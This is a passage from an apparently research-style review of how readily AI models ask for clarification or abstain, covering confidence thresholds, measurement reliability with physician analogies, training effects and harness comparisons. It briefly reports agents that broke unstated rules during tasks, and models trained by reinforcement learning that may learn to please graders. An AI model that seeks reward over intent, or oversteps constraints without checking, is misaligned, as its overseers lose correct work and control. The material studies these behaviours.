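Here C is the model's confidence, T is its implicit threshold and s measures how gradual the change is. The predicted rate stays between 0 and 100%, though T could exceed 100% for a model that nearly always abstained. The thresholds were 38% for Gemma 3 27B, 67.5% for Qwen 80B, 74% for DeepSeek and 77% for GPT-4o. For Qwen, s was 22 points, so it would abstain about a quarter of the time at 90% confidence and about three quarters of the time at 45%. Its threshold is the middle of a gradual change, so two identical runs near it can easily end differently.

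Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily the answer could be found on Wikipedia. To test whether confidence was a cause, the researchers identified the pattern of internal activity that separated Gemma's more confident answers from its less confident ones, then added or subtracted it while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of them when they subtracted the pattern most strongly and 7.0% when they added it most strongly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell slightly, from 59% to 54%, so it was answering far more often without any gain in knowledge. The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to changed confidence and a quarter to a changed decision rule. They could do this only with Gemma, because the method needs access to a model's internal workings.

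They also asked the models to rate their confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings agreed only loosely with the confidence calculated from the models' answer probabilities, and were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But each measure helped predict abstention even when the other was known. A model's stated confidence therefore reflects only part of what drives its decision to abstain.

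Larger models show a similar pattern on programming jobs. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a working program and charging $1 for a faulty one. The model could do half of the jobs. Before each job, it estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. Declining a job requires the same comparison as asking for help, though the two aren't the same.

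All the models overestimated their chances of success, but their decisions closely matched a rule of accepting a job when the estimate passed a threshold. An agent maximizing its average earnings would accept any job with a better than even chance of success, and the models generally required somewhat more than that. Their poor choices therefore came mainly from overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and by the fifth offer was accepting about half of the jobs, which is the right proportion. Its estimates had fallen only a little and were still too high, so its caution was partly compensating for its overconfidence. GPT-4.1 barely changed after similar failures.

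Barkan and colleagues also asked models for an estimate after every step of longer software repairs. On average, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. An agent that applies a fixed threshold to estimates like these becomes less likely to ask as a task goes on, even if its actual chance of success hasn't improved.

### How many runs it takes

Before calling a threshold or an ask rate a habit of the model, researchers need to know that measuring it again would give much the same figure. Health researchers had this problem when insurers began to issue "report cards" on individual doctors. *The Unreliability of Individual Physician "Report Cards"* (Hofer, Hayward and colleagues, 1999) studied 232 doctors who cared for 3,642 patients with diabetes. The study adjusted for how ill the patients were and found that differences between doctors accounted for at most 4% of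 the variation in hospital stays, clinic visits, laboratory costs and blood sugar control. The rest came from chance and from unrecorded differences between patients.

A small share like this can still show up clearly in an average over enough patients. If r is the share of the variation due to the doctor and n is the number of patients, then

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Reliability is the share of the variation between doctors' averages that reflects real differences between them. When r is 4% and a doctor has the typical 16 patients, reliability is 0.40, so the other 60% of the variation is noise. Researchers often want a reliability of at least 0.80 before making decisions about an individual, which would take about 100 patients per doctor. At the largest of the three sites, none of the more than 250 doctors had over 85 patients with diabetes.

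Ignoring this exaggerates the differences. In the raw figures, doctors near the top of the range for laboratory costs spent $113 more a year on each patient than doctors near the bottom. When Hofer and colleagues moved each doctor's figure towards the average, moving less reliable figures further, the gap shrank to about $40. The problem extends beyond the 1990s and beyond individual doctors. *Using Consistently Low Performance to Identify Low-Quality Physician Groups*, which covers 890 groups of doctors between 2016 and 2019, found that the group explained only 0.6% to 5.8% of the variation, depending on the measure, with diabetes measures at both ends of that range.

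The same caution applies to models. Suppose one model asks a question in 20 of 50 runs and another asks in 26 of 50. Their ask rates are 40% and 52%, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60/50 + 0.52 × 0.48/50) ≈ 0.10

The 95% confidence interval for the difference therefore runs from about −7 to +31 percentage points. This includes zero, so these totals don't show that one model asks more often than the other. If both models asked 46% of the time, a gap of six or more questions would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. Researchers would need about 270 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 12 percentage points.

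The best estimate of the gap is also smaller than 12 points. Suppose models' true ask rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds an error of about 7 points to a rate measured over 50 runs. The reliability is then 10²/(10² + 7²), or 0.67, and the estimated gap shrinks to 0.67 × 12, or 8 points. With 100 runs, the reliability would be 0.80.

Giving both models the same tasks helps, because their choices can then be compared task by task. If the second model asked on all 20 tasks where the first did, and on six more, that would be fairly good evidence of a difference. If instead only the second model asked on 16 tasks and only the first asked on 10, the totals could still be 20 and 26, but the evidence would be weak.

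Repeating a few tasks many times is less useful than it seems. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates variation between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, differences between tasks accounted for 30% to 77% of the variation, depending on the model. If that share were 50%, running ten tasks five times each would give about as much information about a model's general ask rate as running 17 different tasks once each.

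Models may still be easier to tell apart than doctors. In *Business Arena* (2026), where AI agents run businesses in a simulated market, differences between models explained 65% of the variation in final wealth, and the average of ten runs had a reliability of 0.94. But all the runs took place in the same simulated market, so the ranking might not hold in another. With DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's 250 cases, each escalation rate has a margin of error of at most about 6 points, before allowing for any similarity between cases. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, though it could easily explain the one-point gap between GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick.

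### Other wordings, tasks and versions

A measurement can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on the exact wording of the prompt. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms from psychology for this distinction. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions of the prompt that differ only in irrelevant details. Running the same prompt more times improves only test-retest reliability.

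Kumaran and colleagues found a case of the second problem when they told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given level. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until that level reached 80%, and on only about a third after that. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction. When the required level was 100%, 13 of the paraphrases made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions. A researcher who had tried only the original wording would have concluded that Gemma hardly ever abstains.

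Other behaviour is less sensitive to wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of which of two problems a model deals with first, tested rewritten versions of its questions and found no reliable change in the answers of the four models it checked. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that rewording shifted models' preferences much less than changing the setting they were working in. Researchers have to test whether a threshold for asking is robust to rewording, ideally against a standard they choose beforehand. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how original models are when they invent creatures, applied such a standard to six wordings. Two wordings counted as equivalent only if they ranked the models in nearly the same order (a correlation of at least 0.9) and gave similar scores. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75, so most pairs failed.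 DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured their thresholds with one basic wording, so it is unclear how many of the gaps between models would remain if the wording changed.

A fifth set of cases used a different kind of task, in which models predicted whom a person would want a driverless car to save in an unavoidable accident. Qwen3.5-9B was right 61% of the time with the hints. Given its threshold of 56%, it should have escalated fewer than half of these cases, but it escalated 68%. It was still the least likely to escalate of the six models tested, so its position relative to the others carried over better than its threshold did. A high escalation rate is reasonable here because a mistake about who should die matters more than one about a hotel booking, but it means a threshold measured on bookings can't simply be applied to other tasks.

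Qwen3.5-9B's overconfidence seems more consistent across studies. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before starting tasks that involved typing commands into a computer. Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 points on one set of tasks and 41 on a harder one, compared with 13 and 15 for GLM-5.2, a larger model. Here the model stated its confidence as a number, whereas DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred it from behaviour, so the same measurement error is unlikely to explain both results.

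Llama models give the opposite impression. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the models most ready to escalate in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment. But Kumaran and colleagues dropped an earlier version, Llama 3.1 70B, from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, although they had told the model that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The two studies used different versions, tasks and wording, any of which could explain the difference.

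A model's confidence may or may not change in a consistent direction with new versions. On 1,140 short programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell steadily from the less capable Claude models to the more capable ones, but they saw no such trend among GPT or Llama models. Companies that rely on a measured threshold would therefore need to measure it again whenever they change the model, preferably on their own tasks.

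## How training makes a model more or less ready to ask

A company that switches to a new version of a model may find that the new version asks for human input far more or far less often than the old one, even though the company's own instructions and software haven't changed. The developer has changed something in training, usually several things at once, and seldom publishes the details. Researchers have tested some of the likely causes on small open models, but the case for others is based on reasoning about what training rewards.

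### Judging a question before anyone answers it

In preference training, a rater usually sees only the conversation so far and the possible next replies. Suppose a user asks for last quarter's sales. One reply gives a total for the calendar quarter, and another asks whether the user means the fiscal or calendar quarter. The total looks like a finished answer, while the value of the question depends on a later reply that the rater never sees.

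Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this is why models so often assume one meaning and answer. They call this explanation speculation, and their experiments test a remedy without testing the explanation. In their method, raters reply to each clarifying question according to what they would have meant by the request, then read the resulting answer before choosing between responses. Several raters judge each request because they may mean different things by it, and the preferred response is the one that gives the most raters the answer they wanted.

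Suppose six of ten raters mean calendar quarters and four mean fiscal quarters. Immediately giving the total for the calendar quarter satisfies six raters, while asking which quarter they mean satisfies all ten if the model then uses their replies correctly, so training favours asking. If all ten mean calendar quarters, both responses satisfy everyone, and Zhang and colleagues break the tie in favour of answering immediately.

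That tie-break is the only penalty their scheme puts on asking a question. If nine raters in ten mean calendar quarters, asking still scores higher, by ten to nine, although it delays nine people to help one. If a question is a quarter as bad as an error, as in the earlier example of the quarterly report, the model should ask when six of ten raters agree but answer at once when eight do. Training a model that asks too little on such labels could therefore make it ask too much.

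### What the new labels changed

Zhang and colleagues simulated the raters using factual questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators had recorded the different answers a question could have depending on how it was read, and each answer stood for one user. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on clarifying questions written by GPT-4, then trained them further on preferences. One version learned from an existing reward model, a program that scores responses, which had been built from 3.8 million preferences between single replies. Another learned from whether each simulated user got the right answer.

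The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. Like Ask-F1, F1 combines precision and recall, but here it measures final answers rather than the questions a model asks.

| Model | Answers at once | Asks, after fine-tuning on examples | Asks, after single-reply preferences | Asks, after outcome preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
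| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Outcome preferences beat single-reply preferences by 4 to 6 points on every model. But all the models in the last three columns asked a question every time, so the gain came from better questions, not a greater readiness to ask.

A second experiment bears more directly on readiness, because the models could either ask or answer. After fine-tuning on examples of both, Llama 2 asked on 12% of the test questions, Llama 3 on 40% and Gemma on 43%. Training on outcome preferences raised these figures to 56%, 57% and 61%. This is good evidence that preference labels can greatly change how often a model asks. It doesn't show that ordinary labels had lowered the rate before, since Zhang and colleagues did not train matching models on single-reply preferences.

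The models learned less about when to ask. Llama 2's decisions matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a system that asked equally often but at random. It did somewhat better at recognising when it could safely answer at once (61.9% compared with 55.4%). Its F1 score rose from 21.3 to 24.3, but most of that improvement came from asking more, since asking at random at the new rate would have achieved 23.4.

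Unlike real users, the simulated users also knew the answers. The researchers discarded any reply that contained the expected answer word for word, but a reply could still hint at it. Always asking, followed by training on outcomes, raised Llama 3's score even on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions help a model recover answers in general, but some of the help may have come from hints that a real user, not knowing the answer, couldn't give.

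Preference training might also lead a model to ask fewer questions by making it more confident. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models' probabilities match their accuracy fairly well after pretraining but lose this calibration after training on human preferences. They also cite earlier findings that preferences between single replies encourage overconfident language.

### Following one model through preference training

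In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tested a model repeatedly during its training. They counted three ways people establish that they understand each other: clarification requests, follow-up questions that seek more detail, and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took conversations in which one person was teaching, persuading or emotionally supporting another, and had the model write that person's next message from the same point in the conversation.

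GPT-3.5 almost never asked for clarification. In the teaching conversations, 3.8% of the teachers' messages were clarification requests, compared with 0.6% of the model's. In emotional support, the figures were 3.1% and zero. The model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain any of the three behaviours.

To look for a cause, the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and saved ten checkpoints (copies of the model at successive points) from each. During fine-tuning on example conversations, they found no consistent change in how well the model agreed with people about when to use each of the three behaviours. During preference training, agreement fell for all three. The correlation between the amount of training and agreement on clarification was −0.78.

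The experiment supports the claim that preference training made Mistral worse at choosing when to clarify, but not that it made clarification rarer. Clarification requests rose from 0.47% of messages before preference training to 0.93% after it, a difference well within the margin of error, while follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%. This was also a single training run, and another might have gone differently.

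Other models trained on real human preferences showed a similar pattern. Llama 7B models used the three behaviours 7% less often on average after one method of preference training and 12% less often after another. Their agreement with people fell by around 40% in both cases.

The training data are a plausible reason. In the preference data used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. But an AI model produced those preferences, so they can't show what human raters dislike. The count also included every question, even "Is there anything else I can help with?", and responses with questions may have been worse in other ways. A better test would use pairs of responses that are equally good apart from the question.

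These were small or early models, and the pattern isn't a permanent result of preference training. The newer models at the top of the HiL-Bench leaderboard also went through several stages of training, and their scores require asking good questions on most tasks.

### Scored tasks with nobody to ask

Reinforcement learning on scored tasks could discourage questions more strongly, because many of these tasks come with complete instructions and no person to consult. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which an automated scorer in a test environment checks only whether the agent completed the task. The agent is then rewarded for acting in every situation, even when a person would have wanted it to stop.

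Suppose an agent that knows what the user wants writes a correct report 80% of the time. If it doesn't know which quarters the user means, it guesses right half the time, so it succeeds in 40% of attempts. The scorer gives full marks for a correct report and nothing for anything else. If nobody can reply, asking a question ends the attempt.

| Training task | Average score for acting | Average score for asking |
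|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions, nobody replies | 80% | 0% |
| Missing information, nobody replies | 40% | 0% |
| Missing information, a person replies | 40% | 80% |
| Complete instructions, a person replies | 80% | 80% |

Scoring only the finished work still rewards a model for asking when information is missing and a person replies. The pressure to guess comes mainly from which tasks are chosen and from having no one there to answer. But when the instructions are complete and a person replies, the score doesn't penalize pointless questions. A developer who simply added a helpful simulated user to every task could therefore produce an agent that asks about everything.

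The mix of training tasks also affects how much an agent gains by learning when to ask. Suppose 90% of tasks have complete instructions and nobody to reply, while 10% lack some information and have someone who can supply it. An agent that always acts averages 76%, and one that always asks averages 8%. An agent that asks only when information is missing and someone can reply averages 80%. That is only four points better than always acting, so training might produce a habit of acting long before it produces good judgement about when to ask.

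This argument assumes that an unanswered question ruins the attempt. If the harness lets the agent continue without a reply, asking might waste only a step, and training would discourage it much less. Few developers describe their training tasks in enough detail for outsiders to tell which applies.

### How a habit spreads or dies out

The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives a way to calculate how quickly such a habit might change. Suppose a model asks in a share *a* of its attempts, and training carries attempts forward in proportion to their scores. Let *w*₁ be the average score when it asks, *w*₀ the average when it acts, and *w* the average over all attempts. In this simple case, the equation gives

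change in ask rate = a × (1 − a) × (w₁ − w₀) / w

With the mixture of tasks above, *w*₁ is 8% and *w*₀ is 76%. If the model starts by asking in 20% of attempts, whatever the task, its average score is 62.4%. A single round of training then changes the ask rate by 0.2 × 0.8 × (8 − 76) / 62.4, or about −17 percentage points, from 20% to under 3%. Real training moves the ask rate in the same direction, but in much smaller steps.

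The formula also shows why a habit that has disappeared may be hard to restore. When *a* is zero, the change is zero, however useful questions would be. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this result in simulated training, where traits associated with high reward became more common and those associated with low reward became rarer, but a trait that never appeared could not change. A developer may therefore have to get a model to ask some questions before it can learn from their results. Zhang and colleagues did this by fine-tuning their models on examples of clarifying questions before preference training.

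In these simulations, a trait could spread because it occurred alongside the reward, even if it didn't cause it. If an agent asks mostly when it is already confused, and fails most of those attempts anyway, training could make it ask less even though the questions did no harm. Rewarding success could also make an agent ask more, since an agent that reads its files carefully may succeed more often and notice more gaps.

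The range of training tasks may matter as much as their scores. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a related conclusion from a toy model, in which reasoning about how to earn reward can come to dominate even if it starts out rare, as long as the training is varied enough.

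Both works chiefly concern models that learn to please their graders, but the reasoning plausibly extends to when models ask questions. If nobody replies in any training environment, acting without asking works everywhere, and adding more environments would reinforce it. If someone replies in some of them, varied training might favour a general habit of checking who is available before deciding what to do.

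Researchers could test this directly by giving the same underspecified tasks to successive checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run and recording how often each asked for input. The missing information would have to be available only from a person, because a model that gets better at searching should ask less about anything it can look up. Researchers would also want to measure confidence at each checkpoint. If the model asked less often while its confidence stayed the same, that would suggest training had lowered the confidence it needs to proceed without asking.

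Outsiders can already do a simple version of this. Olmo 3, an open model, has public checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used them to look for signs that the model had learned to favour whatever its grader would reward, and found none. That doesn't settle whether the same training changed how often Olmo asks for human input, but the checkpoints would work equally well for testing that.

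Comparisons between finished models offer only weak support for the argument. GPT-5.3 Codex, a model specialised for programming, asked the fewest questions in the April results from HiL-Bench, as one would expect if scored programming tasks discourage asking. But GPT-5.4, which isn't specialised for programming, asked nearly as few. Later models did much better, so either their developers trained them on tasks that lacked necessary information and gave them someone to ask, or another part of training offset the pressure to guess.

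### Written guidance on when to ask

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what the user really wants. The company notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks that Claude does on its own, so it suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are easy to see and reverse. It wants Claude to be more cautious before destructive actions, when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay.

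The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec come closer to the threshold model. OpenAI asks its models to consider whether anyone is there to reply, how serious a wrong assumption would be, and how much trouble a question would cause. If nobody is likely to reply, the model should usually state its assumptions and carry on, but it should still ask if a mistake would be too serious. It should ask more at the start of a long and difficult job than it would for a trivial request.

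Both companies recognize that questions have drawbacks, accept a stated assumption as an alternative, and want more checking when mistakes are serious. Neither gives a numerical threshold, so a developer could follow either document and train a model to ask at 60% confidence or at 90%, depending on what the developer counts as genuine ambiguity or too great a drawback. Differences in the documents' wording therefore don't reliably predict differences in how often models ask.

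Written guidance can affect a model only through training or by appearing in its instructions. Anthropic has said that it uses the constitution at several stages of training, and that Claude itself uses it to write example conversations and rank possible responses. When OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended the document to guide the researchers and raters who produce its preference data. In both cases, much of the influence would come through examples and preferences like those Zhang and colleagues studied. If the people or models judging the responses see only the next reply, they may still tend to prefer a complete answer, even when the guidance tells them to value good questions.

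The claim that these passages change how often a model asks is an inference. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model identically, except for omitting the guidance on clarification from one copy's training material, and comparing how often each asks.

### Differences between developers in 2025

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models from five developers in September 2025. One part of the test had 500 simulated requests, each missing crucial information. Another had 500 in which a user wanted the model to make an important life decision for them, such as whether to quit a job, and said they would act on its answer. OpenAI's o3 model marked each response out of ten, deducting points for faults, and the researchers converted the averages to percentages. A model could ask every time and still lose points for vague questions, so the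 scores don't measure how often models ask.

The models averaged 12.8% on asking clarifying questions, and 12 of the 20 scored below 10%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far ahead at 66.9%. GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Anthropic's next Sonnet model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each scored about 33%. Anthropic's lead on this measure thus came largely from one version of one model. If Anthropic had a policy of making its models ask, it didn't work consistently.

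Even the leading score dropped with almost any addition to the request, such as telling Claude to act as a helpful assistant or limiting the length of its reply. Training had evidently made this model more ready to ask in one setting than in others.

Differences between developers were clearer when users wanted the model to decide for them:

| Developer | Average score for leaving important decisions to the user |
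|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60.7% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| xAI | 21.4% |
| OpenAI | 21.2% |

OpenAI's models varied widely around the company's average, from 48.8% for o3 to 3.5% for GPT-4.1 and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 was among the better models at asking for missing information but almost never left an important decision to the user. Training can therefore produce one of these behaviours without the other. In the test of important decisions, a typical response expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

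Marking of decisions was more reliable than one might expect for such a subjective subject. When o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the same responses, their agreement was 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between o3 and the average human rater was 0.72. But the raters applied the researchers' standard, which treats making the decision for the user as a fault. A user who has thought a decision over and just wants a recommendation might prefer GPT-4.1.

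These results describe models that were a year or more behind the leaders by December 2026. They also can't show that the developers' written guidance caused the differences, because every model tested came out before Anthropic's January 2026 constitution and the benchmark doesn't reveal how any of them learned its habits.

### What doctors keep from their training

Medicine has a longer record of how training affects later habits. After medical school, American doctors spend several years in residency, working under supervision in a hospital. Chen, Petterson and colleagues (2014) studied whether doctors who trained in regions with high medical spending later spent more themselves. The study covered 2,851 primary care doctors and 491,948 Medicare patients, according to the American Medical Association's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns*. The doctors had finished their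 residencies between 1992 and 2010.

AJMC's *Residency Has Lasting Effect on Spending Habits of Doctors* (2014) reports that, among doctors practising in high-spending regions, those who had also trained in one spent $1,926 more per patient each year than those who had trained in a low-spending region. After adjusting for differences between patients, doctors and communities, Chen and colleagues estimated a much smaller gap of 7% across all regions.

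The effect may also wear off. The Hospitalist (2015) notes that the difference had disappeared among doctors with 16 years of practice. But those doctors had trained in the early 1990s, when residencies may have differed less from one another. The study compared doctors at different career stages and did not follow the same doctors over time, so it can't fully separate fading habits from changes in training.

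Lower spending could mean good judgement or neglect. Sirovich, Lipner and colleagues (2014) used answers to a national certification exam to investigate this in *The Association Between Residency Training and Internists' Ability to Practice Conservatively*. Doctors from regions with less intensive medical care were better at recognising when to hold back, and could still choose aggressive treatment when a patient needed it. The equivalent for an AI agent would be training that taught it to skip pointless questions but still ask necessary ones.

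Doctors aren't assigned to residencies at random. A doctor who already favours intensive treatment may apply to a hospital known for it, and the hospital may prefer applicants who share its approach. The later difference in spending would then partly reflect who trained where, rather than what they learned there.

*Assessing Correlations of Physicians' Practice Intensity and Certainty During Residency Training* (2015), a survey of trainees in seven programmes in the Philadelphia area, reduced this problem by measuring some of the differences between people. The 325 respondents read 23 short cases and rated whether they would order a test, treatment or consultation. The researchers also recorded the respondents' personality traits, demographics and views of what their hospital expected. Together, all the measured factors explained 27.3% of the variation in how much trainees would order. The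 programme accounted for about 13 percentage points of that, and personality for about 3.

Trainees' certainty, measured by how often they chose "definitely" over "probably", followed a different pattern. Personality explained about 11% of the variation in certainty and the programme only about 1%. Certainty was almost uncorrelated with readiness to order (−0.045). Similarly, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that AI models' confidence and thresholds varied largely independently. The survey still couldn't rule out selection, because trainees might have chosen programmes for reasons that no personality scale would detect. Fewer than half of those invited replied, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

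With AI models, researchers can largely avoid the selection problem. A developer can train two identical copies of a model differently, like sending the same doctor through two residencies. Zhang and colleagues did this by training the same fine-tuned models on different preference labels. Such an experiment can show that a type of training affects how readily a model asks, but not how much that training contributed to the behavior of a commercial model whose training history is unpublished.

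A doctor also continues to learn from colleagues and patients after training ends, whereas a model's internal settings normally stay fixed until the developer trains it again. If residency habits do fade over 16 years of practice, a model's tendency to guess would not fade in the same way, however many wrong reports it produced.

Even a well-trained doctor's restraint can also weaken after training, and it seems to depend partly on where the doctor works. Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, studied 2,714 newly certified internists who moved to a different region after residency. They compared each doctor's ability to choose appropriately conservative care at the end of residency and ten years later. Moving to a region where doctors treated patients more intensively was associated with a decline in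 that ability. Differences in initial ability can't explain the result, because the researchers had measured every doctor at the end of residency, but doctors who were already inclined to change may have chosen different places to work.

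## How instructions and software change the rate of asking

Weng and colleagues tested doctors ten years apart, but a new workplace can change a doctor's practice much sooner. Molitor (2018), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, followed American cardiologists who moved from one region to another. Before moving, cardiologists in the same region treated similar patients in similar ways, even if they later went to very different places. This makes it less likely that they chose regions that suited their existing habits. In the first year after a move, a cardiologist's treatment rate changed by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for every point of difference between the two regions.

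Suppose cardiologists in one region perform a procedure on 40% of heart patients, and those in another perform it on 60%. Within a year of moving from the first region to the second, a cardiologist would be performing it on between 52% and 56% of patients. By this measure, the surroundings account for 60–80% of the difference between regions, and the doctors account for the rest.

Doctors in general seem to keep more of their habits when they move. *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization* (Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2024) used a 20% sample of older Medicare patients from 1998 to 2013, covering all specialties. Doctors who moved closed only about 40% of the gap between their old and new regions in how much care they gave each patient. Their patients also changed with the move, so the workplace doesn't account for all of that 40%.

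The researchers then estimated why some regions use more care than others. Doctors explained at least a third of the difference, patients' health and preferences about half, and the practice environment, such as hospital capacity and local norms, less than 15%. For cardiologists alone, however, the doctors explained little and the environment more, as in Molitor's study. Badinski and colleagues suggest that this may be because cardiologists depend on expensive facilities. *Providers, Peers and Patients*, a study of Swedish cardiologists who changed hospitals between 2004 and 2013, found that they quickly adapted their choice of stents to the new hospital, and that the physical setting and their new colleagues contributed equally to the change.

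How much of a doctor's habit comes from the surroundings therefore depends on the kind of doctor and on how much the work relies on the equipment and people nearby.

### Five models in four harnesses

Researchers can change an AI model's surroundings by running it on the same tasks in a different harness. The new harness could change how often the model asks for input, since it may have no tool for asking or may allow questions only during planning. Its instructions may describe a user who wants to be consulted or one who doesn't. It also controls which files and notes reach the model, which affects whether the model detects a gap in its information and can fill it without help.

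The closest equivalent to Molitor's study is *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026). It adapted 48 tasks, such as setting the permissions on a shared folder or producing a sales report, from two existing collections. Each task had one version with complete instructions and six in which the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

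Nobody answered the agents' questions. An AI model labeled the runs in which an agent had asked for something, and the researchers audited the labels. Their figures combine requests for permission with requests for information. The table gives the average ask rate over the six underspecified versions.

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | OpenClaw | NullClaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 3.0% | 47.3% | 18.2% |
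| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 8.7% | 33.0% | 15.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 5.9% | 32.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 19.4% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 5.6% | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| Average | 10.7% | 9.5% | 8.5% | 26.6% | 13.8% |

Because there are only four harnesses, a single unusual one, NullClaw, determines whether the harness or the model appears to matter more. With all four included, the standard deviation is 7.4 percentage points between harness averages and 3.9 between model averages, which suggests that the harness matters more. When Huang and colleagues left out NullClaw, whose difference from the other three accounts for almost all of the variation between harnesses, the standard deviation fell to 0.9 points between harnesses and 2.7 between models, which reverses the conclusion.

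It isn't clear why agents asked so much more in NullClaw. Its settings confined the agent to its own workspace and turned off its memory, which may have left it with fewer ways to find answers. But agents in NullClaw also asked about 6 points more often than agents elsewhere when the instructions were complete, so part of the difference was a readiness to ask whether or not anything was missing. Subtracting each model and harness combination's ask rate on complete instructions still leaves a larger spread between harnesses (5.0 points) than between models (2.6).

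The models also reacted differently to the same change, which the averages don't show. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's ask rate from 3.0% to 47.3% but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 19.4% to 10.5%. For some kinds of gap, the difference was even larger. When context was missing, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in none of its 144 OpenClaw runs but in 57% of its NullClaw runs.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the harness depends on the model. One way to measure it is to predict each figure in the table from the averages alone and compare the prediction with the actual rate. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average is 4.3 points above the overall average of 13.8%, and NullClaw's is 12.8 points above it. Adding both differences to the overall average predicts an ask rate of 30.9% for the pair, but the actual rate is 16 points higher. For GPT-5.6 Sol in NullClaw,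 the same method predicts 25.9%, which is 15 points too high. Each figure comes from 864 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain errors this large.

Across all 20 combinations of model and harness, differences between the harness averages account for a little under half of the variation, differences between the model averages for about an eighth, and the interaction between model and harness for about 40%. Without NullClaw, the harness averages account for only 5% and the model averages for 45%, so harnesses matter more than models only when that one harness is included. Interaction still accounts for the other half, which means the pairing of model and harness matters with or without NullClaw.

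Asking also looks worse in this experiment than it would in ordinary use, because an agent that stopped to wait for a reply never got one. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked with the success rate of the same model and harness on the same task with complete instructions. The average success rate rose from 19.9% to 36.0% in NullClaw and from 22.2% to 29.6% in Codex, which put NullClaw ahead. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the user would supply everything that was missing, even if the agent asked a narrow question.

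### Unclear rules

Agents asked questions in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, 15.6% when context was missing, and 4.9% when constraints were missing. When constraints were ambiguous, they asked in only 5.8% of runs.

An agent that doesn't know a rule can still finish the task, unlike one that doesn't know the goal. When the instructions left out constraints, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, and every completion broke a rule. Nothing went wrong during the work that might have prompted the agents to ask.

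Agents could not easily tell that some rules were missing. In one task, the agent had to find three possible times for a meeting. The complete instructions told it not to open protected profiles or validation packets. The incomplete version left out this ban and told the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful. An agent that followed this instruction had little reason to ask, so it seems harsh to count the result as a failure.

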